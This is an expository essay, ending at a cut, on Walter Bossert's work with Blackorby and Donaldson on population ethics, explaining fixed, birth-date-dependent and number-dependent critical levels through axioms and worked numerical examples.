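# Walter Bossert on critical levels that depend on birth date or population size

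## What a critical level is and why it might vary

Walter Bossert is an economist at the Université de Montréal who works on social choice theory, the formal study of how to rank states of society. He wrote many papers on population ethics with Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson, who both taught economics at the University of British Columbia. The three also wrote a 2005 book, *Population Issues in Social Choice Theory, Welfare Economics, and Ethics*.

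Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes that differ in who lives and how many people live. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, give prenatal care and aid to developing countries as examples of policies that raise this problem. The usual rules of welfare economics do not settle such cases. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the mean. The two always agree when the number of people is the same, but they can disagree when it differs. For example, twenty people at a well-being level of 40 have a higher total than ten people at a level of 50 (800 against 500) but a lower average.

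A population principle is a rule that ranks complete histories of the world, from the remote past to the distant future, including histories with different numbers of people. The principles that Bossert and his co-authors study use only the lifetime utility of each person who ever lives in a history. Lifetime utility is a number for how well a person's whole life goes for that person. Using whole lives avoids a problem that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) point out in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*. Average utilitarianism applied to a single period would favour painlessly killing anyone below the average, provided nobody else suffered from it. Over complete histories, killing someone shortens their life but does not remove them from the count.

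A neutral life has a lifetime utility of zero and is exactly as good for the person as a life without any experiences. Lives above zero are worth living and lives below zero are not.

The three authors deny that a positive number measures how much a person gains by coming into existence. Someone who does not exist has no interests or preferences, and so has no level of well-being to compare with the life she would have had. A person can be glad that she was born, but on their view she cannot reasonably mean that existing is better for her than never having existed. Surviving a dangerous illness is different because she exists either way, so a longer life can be compared with a shorter one.

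If creating a person benefits nobody, the fact that a life is worth living does not by itself show that adding it improves the world. A population principle has to settle that separately by setting a critical level, which is the lifetime utility at which adding one person, with everyone else unaffected, leaves a history equally good. Whether a life is neutral depends on how it goes for the person living it, whereas the critical level is used to rank histories, so the neutral level and the critical level need not coincide.

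### The fixed-level principle

The simplest proposal is to use the same critical level for every history. Blackorby and Donaldson introduced this idea as "critical-level generalized utilitarianism" in *Social criteria for evaluating population change* (1984). In his tribute to Blackorby for the Canadian Economics Association's *CEA Fellow* page, Bossert describes that paper as the starting point of much later work on the subject.

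Write a for the critical level and uᵢ for the lifetime utility of person i. The fixed-level principle gives a history with n people the value

(u₁ − a) + (u₂ − a) + … + (uₙ − a),

and it ranks histories by this value. The same number results from subtracting a from average utility and multiplying by n. With a = 0 the principle is ordinary total utilitarianism.

Suppose two people live in the first history, with utilities of 40 and 30. In the second history, the same two have the same lives, and there is a third person with a utility of 6. With a = 0, the values are 70 and 76, so the larger population is better. With a = 10, the first history is worth 30 + 20 = 50. The third person contributes 6 − 10 = −4, which lowers the value of the second history to 46, so the smaller population is better. If the third person's utility were 10, the two histories would be equally good.

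A positive critical level does not mean that people with utilities between zero and that level would be better off dead, or that the world would be better if they died. Blackorby and colleagues call this a widespread misconception and answer it with a calculation. Suppose the critical level is 2 and two people live, one at 4 and one at 1. The value is 2 − 1 = 1. If the second person died early and her lifetime utility fell from 1 to 0, the value would fall to 2 − 2 = 0. If she had never existed, the value would have been 2. Under the principle, then, creating her makes things worse, and so does killing her once she is alive. With a critical level of zero, her early death and her never existing would be equally bad.

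The generalized version of the principle first passes each utility through a function g, and the value becomes

[g(u₁) − g(a)] + [g(u₂) − g(a)] + … + [g(uₙ) − g(a)].

The function g is continuous and increasing, and g(0) = 0. If g is also strictly concave, so that it flattens as utility rises, an extra unit of utility adds more to the total when it goes to someone badly off than to someone well off. For example, a simple concave g might count each unit in full up to 20 and at half weight above that. Two people at 30 and 10 would then score 25 + 10 = 35, while two people at 20 would score 40, although total utility is 40 in both cases. The critical level is a whatever g is, because a person at a still contributes g(a) − g(a) = 0.

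### The price of zero and the price of a positive level

The case against a = 0 comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A population principle implies the repugnant conclusion if, for any population size n, any positive utility level h and any lower positive level e, some larger population of m people at e is better than n people at h. This includes cases where h is very high and e is barely above neutral. Total utilitarianism implies the conclusion because the total utility of m people at e is m × e, which exceeds n × h whenever m is larger than n × h / e.

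Bossert and his co-authors regard this as unacceptable because it lets mass poverty make up for the loss of good lives. But *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2022) lists several philosophers and economists who think the repugnant conclusion may be acceptable, including R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer.

Blackorby and colleagues show that any principle that counts every added life above neutral as an improvement leads to the repugnant conclusion, unless it sometimes prefers unequal distributions to equal ones with the same total. For example, under such a principle, adding 981 people at 1 to a population of ten people at 100 makes the world better. Sharing the total equally among all 991 people then leaves each person slightly below 2, and an inequality-averse principle cannot count this as a loss. A population of 991 people at exactly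 2 is better still, so it is better than the original ten people at 100. The same steps work for any starting numbers. Avoiding the repugnant conclusion therefore requires a positive critical level for at least some histories.

A positive critical level has its own drawback, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion. As Blackorby and colleagues define it, a principle implies this conclusion if, for any population size n and any utility level below zero, there are a larger population size m and a utility level above zero such that n people at the negative level are better than m people at the positive one. Every principle with a fixed critical level a above zero implies it, because a life with utility between zero and a contributes a negative amount, so enough such lives add up to less than any given number of bad ones. Blackorby and colleagues illustrate this with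 a critical level of 30. One person at −30 gives a value of −60, while four people at 10 give 4 × (−20) = −80, so the principle ranks one miserable life above four lives worth living.

In Arrhenius's version of the sadistic conclusion, adding only people with negative utilities to an existing population can be better than adding only people with positive utilities. Bossert and his two coauthors report that a fixed-level principle avoids this conclusion only if its critical level is zero, but avoids the repugnant conclusion only if the level is positive. No fixed level avoids both, and a more general theorem extends the conflict well beyond fixed-level principles. They choose a positive level and accept the sadistic conclusion.

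### Why the level comes out the same everywhere

Nothing so far requires the critical level to be constant. The argument for a constant level starts from four basic axioms, which Bossert and his co-authors assume throughout.

Strong Pareto applies to two histories in which the same people live. They are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both, and one is better if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Continuity requires trade-offs within a fixed population to be gradual. It excludes rules such as leximin, under which the worst-off person has absolute priority and others matter only to break ties. Under anonymity, two histories are equally good if they differ only in who the people are and not in the utilities. Under the fourth axiom, existence of critical levels, every history has some utility level at which adding a person leaves it equally good.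 This excludes principles on which a larger population is always better, or always worse, however its members fare.

Average utilitarianism passes all four tests, and its critical level varies. Adding someone at the current average leaves the average unchanged, so the critical level is the average itself. For a population of two people at 6 and −14, the critical level is −4, so adding a person at −2 counts as an improvement even though that person's life is not worth living.

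Average utilitarianism does not satisfy existence independence, the axiom that the ranking of two histories must not depend on whether people who are equally well off in both exist at all. Blackorby and colleagues defend the axiom with a story about space travel. A small group leaves Earth and, after several generations in space, founds a colony on a planet of a distant star. The colonists lose contact with Earth, and from then on neither group can affect the other. The colonists now face an important decision and want to know which option is best. If existence independence holds, they can work this out by considering only the colony.

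Under average utilitarianism, the ranking of two options can depend on people whom the decision does not affect. Suppose one option leads to 100 colonists with a well-being of 50 and the other to 200 colonists with a well-being of 40. The first is better if we count only the colonists. But if we also count a million people on Earth with a well-being of 10, the overall average is about 10.004 with the smaller colony and 10.006 with the larger one, so the second is better. This dependence is also a practical problem, because nobody knows how many people lived in the distant past or how well their lives went. A principle that satisfies existence independence can rank the options without this information.

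The same story shows why the axiom forces a single critical level. Suppose that 10 is the critical level for the population of Earth taken alone:

1. By definition, Earth alone is exactly as good as Earth plus one extra person at 10.
2. Add the colony to both histories. The colonists are equally well off in both, so by existence independence the two histories are still equally good.
3. Now take Earth's population out of both. Its members are also equally well off in both, so the tie survives again.

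The colony alone is therefore as good as the colony plus one person at 10, so the critical level for the colony is also 10. The argument doesn't depend on the colony's size or how well its members live. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) give this proof in two lines of algebra in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*.

They then prove that the generalized fixed-level principles are the only population principles that satisfy both the four basic axioms and existence independence. Independence makes the principles additive because it requires populations of equal size to be compared by their sums of transformed utilities, with the same g at every size. The critical level extends this comparison to populations of unequal size. To compare five people with three, we can add two people at a to the smaller group, which by definition leaves its value unchanged, and then compare two groups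 of five. Subtracting 5 × g(a) from each side gives the formula above. The principles avoid the repugnant conclusion only if a is positive.

The theorem does not determine the value of a, and some critics doubt that any single number could be right. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, report that the philosopher John Broome objected in 1992 that a single critical level is hard to identify and to justify. Blackorby and Donaldson replied with a variant that uses an interval of levels but leaves some pairs of histories unranked.

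Letting the critical level vary while keeping the ranking complete requires giving up part of an axiom. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson explored two ways of doing this, one involving strong Pareto. *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995) had put the fixed-level principle into a model with dates, where the same person may be born at different times in different histories. If her lifetime utility and everyone else's are the same in two histories, strong Pareto makes them equally good, so her birth date cannot count. *Birth-date dependent population ethics* (1997), published in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, weakened the axiom so that birth dates could matter, which makes room for discounting.

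The other way keeps strong Pareto and relaxes existence independence. The ranking of two histories may then depend on how many unaffected people there are, such as the long dead or the inhabitants of a lost colony, but it still cannot depend on how well off they are. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002) worked out the resulting principles in *Population Principles with Number‐Dependent Critical Levels*, published in the *Journal of Public Economic Theory*.

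## Critical levels and birth dates

Economic models of the long run usually discount the future. A model that discounts whole lives multiplies the weight of a life by a fixed discount factor for each period before the person's birth. With a factor of 1/2, a lifetime utility of 20 counts as 20 for a person born now, 10 for a person born one period later and 5 for a person born two periods later. The weight depends on the date of birth and applies to the whole life, so an old person and a young person alive at the same time have different weights.

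Strong Pareto rules out discounting lifetime utilities by birth date, as Blackorby and colleagues showed in their 1995 *Econometrica* paper. Suppose Ana could be born in either of two successive periods, her lifetime utility would be 20 either way, and the choice affects nobody else. Strong Pareto requires the two histories to be equally good, but a discount factor of 0.5 counts her utility as 20 if she is born in the first period and 10 if she is born in the second. Any discount factor other than 1 produces the same conflict.

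Two years later, Blackorby and colleagues asked what assumptions would allow discounting. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson returned to the subject in *Intertemporal Social Evaluation* (2005), using a simpler setting in which the same people live in every history. They explain there that they study principles they do not endorse because discounting is important in economic models, and listing the axioms behind it shows which ethical judgements its users are making.

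### A Pareto axiom for matching birth dates

Their model divides time into periods of any chosen length. A history specifies each person's lifetime utility, period of birth and length of life. Nobody lives longer than some maximum number of periods, which can be as large as we like.

The weakened axiom applies strong Pareto only when each person has the same birth date in both histories. It does not cover Ana's case, because her birth date differs, so a principle may now prefer one date to the other.

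Length of life still has no influence of its own. Two histories are equally good if they differ only in that Ana lives for sixty years in one and ninety in the other, with the same birth date and a lifetime utility of 20 in both. (The 2005 paper also has versions of the axiom that let length of life count, with parallel results.) An adapted form of anonymity also holds. If two people swap both their utilities and their birth dates, the new history is as good as the old one. The ranking can therefore depend on when people are born, but not on who they are.

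### From the dead to everyone unaffected

The next axiom, independence of the utilities of the dead, concerns people whose lives are already over in both histories and who had the same lifetime utility, birth date and length of life in each. It requires that the ranking of the histories not depend on how high those utilities were. Blackorby and colleagues describe the axiom as a relative of existence independence and credit Peter Hammond and Jeff McMahan with similar ideas.

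The axiom excludes only completed lives from consideration. Someone alive at the moment of decision may die now in one history and live on in another. Her past still matters because her lifetime utility depends partly on the years she has already had.

Taken alone, this is a weak requirement. Its formal version applies only if everyone in one group has died before anyone in the other is born, so it has no effect if generations always overlap.

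In the 1997 paper, which allows population size to vary, the axiom leads to recursive principles. Roughly, such a principle summarizes the later generations in a single index, combines that index with the generation before them, and repeats this back to the first generation. With three successive generations, the trade-off between the second and the third cannot depend on how well off the first was, but the trade-off between the first and the second may depend on the third. The value of a history therefore need not be a sum.

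To get a sum, Blackorby and colleagues added two more axioms, the individual substitution principle and individual intertemporal equivalence. The 2005 theorem for a fixed population needs only the second. Individual intertemporal equivalence means that we can move anyone's birth to any period and leave the history equally good if we change her lifetime utility by a suitable amount, which must not depend on how well off other people are. For example, under the discounted sum described at the start, a life with utility 20 can move one period later if its utility rises to 40.

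The proof by Blackorby and colleagues uses this freedom to create the clean break that the independence axiom requires. Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara are all born in the same period in each of two histories. Ana's and Ben's utilities differ between the histories, but Clara's does not.

1. In each history, postpone Ana's and Ben's births by the maximum length of a life, and adjust their utilities so that the history stays equally good.
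2. Clara is now dead before either of them is born. By independence of the utilities of the dead, we can change her utility, by the same amount in both histories, without affecting the ranking.
3. Move Ana's and Ben's births back to where they were and undo the adjustments. The adjustments never depended on Clara's utility, so Ana and Ben return to their original levels.

The original comparison therefore doesn't depend on Clara's utility, even though she was a contemporary of the others. The independence axiom, which was stated only for the dead, thus extends to everyone who is unaffected. A standard theorem then shows that, with at least three people, a continuous and anonymous ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and this broader independence must compare sums of transformed utilities. This covers the case in which all births fall in one period, and individual intertemporal equivalence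 reduces every other case to it.

The resulting birth-date-dependent principle ranks histories by the sum of terms f(u, s), one for each person, where u is the person's lifetime utility and s is the period in which they are born. The function f is continuous and increasing in u. The 1997 paper also uses this kind of sum to compare populations of different sizes, which generalizes the fixed-level principle.

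### What happens to the critical level

Once the sum covers populations of different sizes, the critical level for births in period s is the utility at which f(u, s) equals zero, so a person at that level adds nothing to the total. The assumptions so far don't require this utility to be the same for every s. If an early birth contributes u − 10 and a late birth contributes u − 20, the critical level is 10 for early births and 20 for late ones. Adding a person with utility 15 then improves a history if she is born early and makes it worse if she is born late.

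Geometric discounting, in which the weight changes by the same factor each period, requires one more axiom, stationarity. Under this axiom, postponing every birth in two histories by the same number of periods does not change their ranking. In the fixed-population proof, this implies that postponing all births by one period can only multiply the terms by a positive number and add a constant. The multipliers for different delays must also be consistent. For example, a delay of five periods must multiply the terms by as much as a delay of two followed by a delay of three. The multipliers must therefore be powers of a single number d, which is the discount factor. A value below 1 favours earlier births, a value above 1 favours later births, and d = 1 means no discounting.

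The added constant matters here. With a fixed population, both histories contain the same number of terms, so a constant added to each term cancels out. The 2005 theorem can therefore ignore it, but for the same reason the theorem leaves the critical level open. Consider a principle that gives births in successive periods the terms

u − 10, u/2 − 10, u/4 − 10, …

It ranks populations of equal size exactly as ordinary discounting with a factor of 1/2 does, but its critical levels are 10, 20, 40 and so on, doubling each time.

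Applying stationarity to populations of different sizes excludes this principle. Suppose the critical level for births in period 0 is 10. Then a history is as good as the same history with one more person, born in period 0 with a utility of 10. By stationarity, the two histories are still equally good if every birth in both is postponed by five periods, so 10 is also the critical level for births in period 5. The same holds for any other delay, so the constant must be zero, and f(u, s) equals dˢ × f(u, 0).

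In terms of the transformation g and the fixed level a, a person born in period s then contributes

dˢ × [g(u) − g(a)].

This fits the 1997 result, in which stationarity leads to geometric discounting. It also fits how later economists have used that result. Renström and Spataro, in *The Optimum Growth Rate for Population under Critical-Level Utilitarism*, cite the 1997 paper for a discounted sum in which every generation has the same critical level.

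The following contributions come from a critical level of 10 and a discount factor of 1/2, with g leaving utilities unchanged.

| Lifetime utility | Born in period 0 | Born in period 1 | Born in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −6 | −3 | −1.5 |

Discounting changes how much a birth counts but not whether it is an improvement. The critical level itself can vary with the date of birth only if we give up stationarity.

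### The case against counting birth dates

Blackorby and colleagues reject all of these principles, whether the birth date changes the critical level or only the weight. If the term f depends on the birth date at some utility, it is higher for one date than for another. Because f is continuous, it is still higher for the first date if the person's utility there is slightly lower. Under such a principle, some changes in birth date are therefore improvements even though they make someone worse off and nobody better off.

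With the critical levels from above, 10 for early births and 20 for late ones, a person born early with a utility of 15 adds 15 − 10 = 5. If she is instead born late with a utility of 16, she adds 16 − 20 = −4. The early birth makes the history better by 9, although it is worse for her and makes no difference to anyone else.

A constant critical level does not remove the problem. With a level of 10 and a discount factor of 1/2, a life at 30 in period 0 contributes 20, while the same person's life at 40 one period later contributes 15. Lives below the critical level produce the opposite bias. A life at −10 in period 0 contributes −20 and a life at −20 one period later contributes −15, so under this principle it is better to postpone a miserable life and make it more miserable.

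Such verdicts conflict with a requirement that the authors take from the philosopher Robert Goodin, that if one history is better than another, it should be better for at least one person. The authors conclude that strong Pareto should apply whether or not birth dates match. The term f then cannot depend on the date, and for a fixed population the principle is a plain sum of transformed utilities.

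All of this assumes that the same person could be born at different times. The authors defend this assumption by saying that pregnancies vary in length, so a person's birth date can vary over several months. They say that this is enough for their results, but they do not explain how a shift of months can replace the much longer shifts in their proof. A short shift is enough for the objection to discounting itself, though, provided that the periods are short too.

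A more radical reply is that any change in birth date, however small, produces a different person. Strong Pareto would then never apply to a comparison between two birth dates for one person, so it could not rule out discounting. In response, Blackorby and colleagues propose merging strong Pareto with anonymity. The merged axiom again rules out discounting, because it makes two histories with the same number of people equally good whenever they contain the same utilities, regardless of who has them or when those people are born.

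The merged axiom is harder to defend, however. The original objection to discounting was that it can approve of a change that harms someone and benefits nobody. If the early child and the late child are different people, neither is worse off than she would otherwise have been, so that objection no longer applies. The axiom then rests on the claim that equally good lives should count equally whenever they begin. The authors think this claim has strong ethical appeal, and many readers will agree, but defenders of discounting deny it.

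### Discounting and the burden on the present

Two practical arguments for discounting remain. The first is that without discounting, the total may be infinite if there are infinitely many periods. Blackorby and colleagues dismiss this because, they say, the lifetime of the universe is known to be finite. This claim is stronger than they need, since their model only requires that finitely many people ever live.

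They take the other argument more seriously. If future people count fully, large sacrifices today may be justified by even larger gains in the distant future. They give an example in which discounting requires a sacrifice from the present generation, although it seems to protect that generation from such demands. One person is born in each of three successive periods, and the two possible histories have utilities of (28, 4, 44) and (24, 24, 24).

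Without discounting, the totals are 76 and 72, so the unequal history is better, and the first person has 28. With a discount factor of 1/2, the totals are 28 + 2 + 11 = 41 and 24 + 12 + 6 = 42, so the equal history is better, and the first person has only 24. A critical level would not change either ranking, because both histories have the same number of births in each period.

The ranking reverses because the first and third people both do better in the unequal history, at the second person's expense. Discounting cuts the third person's gain from 20 to 5 but the second person's loss only from 20 to 10, and the first person's gain of 4 is too small to make up the difference. With these numbers, the ranking reverses only for discount factors between about 0.28 and 0.72. The example refutes the claim that discounting always helps the present generation, but it does not show how often discounting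 hurts it. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1998), in *The Value of Limited Altruism*, study the effects of changing the discount factor more generally.

Their own remedy is to keep the ranking unchanged but limit the sacrifices people are obliged to make. If the best history would require the present generation to give up most of its consumption, they regard that sacrifice as supererogatory, meaning good but beyond duty. Society can then set a minimum utility for the present generation and choose the best history that meets it.

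Suppose society must choose between two histories, (10, 60, 60) and (25, 45, 45). The undiscounted totals are 130 and 115, so the first is better. A floor of 20 for the first person excludes it, so society chooses the second. A discount factor of 1/2 leads to the same choice, with totals of 55 and 58.75, but it implies that the second history is better. With the floor, we can still say that the first history is better and that nobody has a duty to bring it about. How high the floor should be is a separate ethical question, and the paper gives no figure.

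### Why the ranking cannot ignore the past

Models that evaluate each period separately are convenient because a planner can ignore the past, and they often use discounted sums. In *Intertemporally Consistent Population Ethics*, first printed in the *Japanese Economic Review* in 1997, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002) examined when rankings of single periods can agree with a timeless ranking of whole histories. Given some basic assumptions, the only principles that achieve this agreement are sums of transformed utilities with geometric discounting and a critical level of zero. The same holds if each period's ranking can also depend on future utilities but not past ones.

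A small example shows why a positive level fails. Assume a lifetime critical level of 10 and no discounting, and consider two possible changes to the present period:

- Ana, who is already alive, survives for one more period and gains 5 units of utility. Her lifetime utility rises by 5, so the history improves by 5.
- Bea is born, lives for one period and has a lifetime utility of 5. She contributes 5 − 10 = −5, so the history gets worse.

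Both changes add one living person whose present and future utility is 5, so an evaluation that ignores the past must treat them alike. The timeless ranking, however, counts only one of them as an improvement. This conflict disappears only if the critical level is zero.

A critical level of zero leads to the repugnant conclusion, even with discounting. If everyone in two histories is born in the same period, the discount factor multiplies both totals equally, so a large enough population with lives barely above neutral still has the larger total. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2013), in *Temporal Consistency*, a chapter of their 2005 book that went online later, note that these principles at least do not imply that people should be killed. They still consider the repugnant conclusion too serious a drawback, and replace both consistency requirements with independence of the existence of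 the dead. Under this condition, people whose lives are over and were the same in both histories do not affect the ranking, but the past years of anyone who might yet live on still count.

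## Critical levels and the number of people who ever live

The other way to vary the critical level is to make it depend on how many people ever live, rather than on birth dates. Many of us think that an extra person adds more to the world when there are few others than when there are billions. The philosopher Thomas Hurka turned this thought into a family of principles in *Value and population size* (1983), setting aside the effects that extra people have on those who already exist. He argued that in a wide range of cases his principles have more attractive consequences than the total or the average principle.

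Hurka's principles resemble total utilitarianism in small populations and average utilitarianism in large ones. Bossert and colleagues recount that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave a fully specified version in 1986. Ng's "number-dampened" principle multiplies average utility by f(n), a positive number that depends on the population size n and never falls as n grows. If f(n) = n, the result is total utility, and if f(n) is constant, the principle ranks histories by average utility. In a compromise between the two, f(n) rises at first and then levels off. Blackorby and colleagues give an example in which f(n) is 1 for one person, 2 for two, 2.6 for three and 3 for four or more. This matches the total principle for populations of one and two and the average principle for populations of four or more.

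To find the critical level c for n people with average utility μ, we set the values before and after the addition equal:

f(n) × μ = f(n + 1) × (nμ + c) / (n + 1).

Solving for c gives a multiple of μ that depends on n. With the multipliers above, the critical level is zero for one person, 0.31μ for two people, 0.47μ for three and μ for four or more. If average utility is negative, the critical level can be negative. For three people at −30, it is −14. Adding a fourth person at −10 therefore counts as an improvement, because it raises the value from 2.6 × (−30) = −78 to 3 × (−25) = −75. Such additions can also count as improvements under average utilitarianism.

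Blackorby and colleagues find negative critical levels unacceptable, and they show that other compromises between the total and the average also have them. The philosopher Alan Carter suggested in 1999 that the value of a history should increase with both the total and the average. If everyone is at −10, adding a person at zero makes the history better, because it raises the average and leaves the total unchanged. Adding a person at −10 makes the history worse, because it lowers the total and leaves the average unchanged. The critical level must therefore be negative, somewhere between −10 and zero.

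In *What Should We Do About Future Generations?* (1989), Ng recommended the total principle, rather than his own formula, for impartial comparisons, and he accepted the repugnant conclusion.

### A level that depends only on numbers

Blackorby and colleagues keep the idea that numbers matter in their 2002 paper, but they remove average utility from the critical level. Under their number-dependent principles, which they also call number-sensitive, the level depends on how many people ever live and on nothing else. Write cₖ for the critical level when k people exist. A history with n people then has the value

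(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) − (c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ₋₁).

We can read the formula as adding people one at a time. The first person contributes u₁ − c₀, the second u₂ − c₁, and so on. The order makes no difference, because the sum of the utilities and the sum of the critical levels stay the same, so nobody counts for less because she was born late. c₀ is the critical level for a history in which nobody ever lives. If the ranking leaves that history out, c₀ can be any number, since it is subtracted exactly once from the value of every other history.

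Suppose the critical level is zero for a population of one and 30 for every larger population, with c₀ = 0. If everyone has a utility of 20, the values for populations of one to six are

20, 40, 30, 20, 10, 0.

The second life at 20 improves the history, and each later one makes it worse. With a fixed critical level of 30, even the second life would make it worse.

The number of people who ever live affects only the amount subtracted. An extra unit of utility for someone who exists anyway adds one unit to the value, whether she is one of two people or one of a hundred. Under Ng's formula with the multipliers above, it would add 1 in the population of two but only 0.03 in the population of a hundred. Under the new principles, we can also easily avoid negative critical levels by choosing levels that are all zero or higher.

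The generalized version transforms both the utilities and the critical levels:

[g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ)] − [g(c₀) + … + g(cₙ₋₁)].

If all the levels are equal, this is the generalized fixed-level principle.

### Deriving the formula from utility independence

Unless all the levels are equal, these principles violate existence independence. They satisfy the weaker axiom of utility independence, under which the ranking may depend on the number of unaffected people but not on their well-being. Blackorby and colleagues proved that the generalized number-dependent principles are the only ones that satisfy this axiom and the four basic axioms.

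Suppose four people have utilities of 30, 20, 5 and −10, and adding a fifth person at 9 leaves the history equally good. The addition doesn't affect the original four, so by utility independence we can change their utilities to anything without altering the ranking, provided that we make the same change in both histories. Adding a person at 9 to any population of four therefore leaves the history equally good. We cannot also remove one of the four, as we could with existence independence, because that would change the number of unaffected people. The critical level for three people, or for five, may therefore be different.

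Utility independence also applies to populations of equal size, so by the same standard theorem as before, the principle must compare them by sums of transformed utilities. The transformation g could still differ between population sizes, but adding a person at 9 to each of two populations of four rules this out. Each addition leaves the history as good as it was before, so the populations of five rank in the same order as the populations of four. The fifth person contributes the same amount to both sums and cancels out, so the g for populations of five also ranks populations of four correctly. The same argument applies to each size and the next, so the same g works for all sizes.

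To compare populations of different sizes, we add people to the smaller one until the sizes match, as with a fixed level, but the level for each added person now depends on the population size just before they are added. To compare three people with five, we add a fourth person at c₃ and then a fifth at c₄. Suppose that c₀ to c₃ are zero, c₄ is 9 and g leaves utilities unchanged. If the three people are each at 20 and the five are each at 14, the sums are 60 + 0 + 9 = 69 and 70, so the larger population is slightly better. Subtracting c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ = 9 from both sums gives 60 and 61, the values in the formula.

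Conversely, every principle of this form satisfies utility independence, because the unaffected people add the same terms to both totals and the amounts subtracted depend only on the number of people. Total utilitarianism is the only one of Ng's principles that satisfies utility independence. The others weight each person's utility by f(n)/n, which changes with n, so the terms for unaffected people do not cancel when the two populations differ in size.

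### Euclid and his twin

Blackorby and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two independence axioms with Derek Parfit's example of a family. A single parent has a child with a disability, whose lifetime utility will be zero without extra resources. The parent can spend these resources on the child, which gives the parent a utility of 6 and the child 5. Or the parent can have a second child and spend the resources on that child, which gives the parent 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6.

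The authors add Euclid to this family. He is long dead, and his utility is the same whatever the parent does. They suppose that the critical level is 0 for populations of up to three people and 9 for larger ones. If ξ is Euclid's utility, the history with one child has the value 11 + ξ and the history with two children 12 + ξ, so having the second child is better however good or bad Euclid's life was.

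Now suppose we discover that Euclid had an identical twin, whose utility was also ξ. The history with one child now contains four people and has the value 11 + 2ξ. The history with two children contains five, so we subtract 9, and its value is 3 + 2ξ. Spending the resources on the first child is now better. The second child would have a utility of 6 with or without the twin, but the twin increases the population that child joins from three to four, which raises the critical level from zero to 9.

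The table below compares this principle with others. The number-dampened principle uses the multipliers 1, 2, 2.6 and 3 from above. Each cell gives the better option, with its value first.

| Principle | Euclid at 4 | Euclid at −10 | Euclid and twin, both at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility | Two children (16 to 15) | Two children (2 to 1) | Two children (20 to 19) |
| Average utility | One child (5 to 4) | Two children (0.5 to 0.33) | One child (4.75 to 4) |
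| Number-dampened | One child (13 to 12) | Two children (1.5 to 0.87) | One child (14.25 to 12) |
| Fixed level of 2 | One child (9 to 8) | One child (−5 to −6) | One child (11 to 10) |
| Number-dependent | Two children (16 to 15) | Two children (2 to 1) | One child (19 to 11) |

Under the average and number-dampened principles, the parent needs to know how happy Euclid was. Under the number-dependent principle, his happiness doesn't matter, but the parent still needs to know whether he had a twin. With a fixed level, neither fact matters. One child is better if the fixed level is above 1, and two are better if it is below 1.

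### Counting people whom nobody can count

The authors first object, as in their case for existence independence, that the number of the long dead should not affect what is best for this family, and that nobody knows that number anyway. The same goes for unaffected people in the far future, who also count toward the total. If the critical level rose at 200 billion people instead of at four, the parent would need to know whether more than 200 billion people will ever live, which depends partly on when humanity dies out.

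A defender could reply that we may not need to know exactly how many people will ever live. If the critical level stops changing after the first million people, every history that is still possible is already past that point. But the principle then ranks all those histories exactly as a fixed-level principle would, since the lower levels for the first million people reduce every deduction by the same amount. The variation can affect our decisions only if the level still changes at population sizes that our choices could lead to. We then need at least a rough estimate of the total, which may be good enough for most choices if the level changes slowly.

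Hurka's and Ng's approach has a related difficulty. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, find that two leading principles of this type come close to total utilitarianism under certain assumptions. These are that at least some additions of good lives do not make things worse, along with plausible assumptions about how many people ever live and how well off they are. More generally, Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that many non-additive principles converge with some additive principle when the unaffected population is large enough. For those principles too, so many people may be beyond anyone's influence that the special treatment of small populations hardly matters in practice.

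### How large is a large population?

The other objection concerns how to choose the levels. If the critical level is low in small populations and high in large ones, we have to define "small" and "large". Blackorby and colleagues find it hard to imagine doing this without referring to the carrying capacity of the solar system and the universe, the number of people that their resources could support. They object that this would confuse value with constraints. A population principle is supposed to rank all histories, including impossible ones. Facts about resources come in afterwards, when we ask which of those histories we can bring about.

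For example, suppose the critical level rises from 0 to 9 once the population reaches a tenth of what the solar system can support. If we learned that the solar system can support twice as many people, that population threshold would double. Adding a person with a utility of 6 could then make a history better when we had thought it would make it worse, although nobody in either history would be better or worse off than we had thought.

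A gradual increase does not solve the problem. If we set cₖ = 30k/(k + M), the level rises smoothly from zero towards 30, but it reaches 15 when k = M, so we still have to choose M. The axioms don't determine the fixed level a either, but to choose a we can at least ask how good a life must be for its addition to improve the world. To choose M, we also have to explain why a particular number of people matters, so the number-dependent principles need more justification than the fixed-level ones.

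The best reply to both objections is that the total number of people might matter in itself, and the authors concede that someone could defend utility independence this way. On this view, it may be good that a substantial number of human lives take place, but once many have, further lives have to be better to add anything. Euclid's twin is relevant because he is one of those lives. His happiness does not affect how many people there have been, so the ranking should depend on his existence but not on his utility. It would also be unsurprising that we sometimes cannot tell which history is better, since we often do not know how our choices will affect people's lives either.

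This reply is coherent, but it gets less support from common intuitions than it may seem to. Hurka appealed to animal species, whose members seem to become less valuable as their number grows. But when we worry about a rare species, we usually think of how few members are alive now, whereas the number-dependent principles count everyone who ever lives. If a disaster left ten people alive after a hundred billion had lived, the next birth would count as an addition to a population of more than a hundred billion. Someone who thinks this birth would be especially valuable because only ten people are left needs a different principle.

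A ranking can also depend on population size without being affected by Euclid's twin. In *Population ethics with thresholds*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) use a fixed critical level but add a threshold that depends on the difference between the two population sizes. One history counts as at least as good as another only if its fixed-level value is higher by at least the threshold. Adding the twin to both histories changes neither the difference in size nor the difference in value, so it cannot change the ranking. But some pairs of histories remain unranked because their values are too close together.

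## How the variants rank futures of different sizes

Suppose the critical level is 0 while fewer than 100 people exist and 10 from then on. The first hundred people then incur no deduction, and a history with n people, where n is at least 100, has the value

total utility − 10 × (n − 100).
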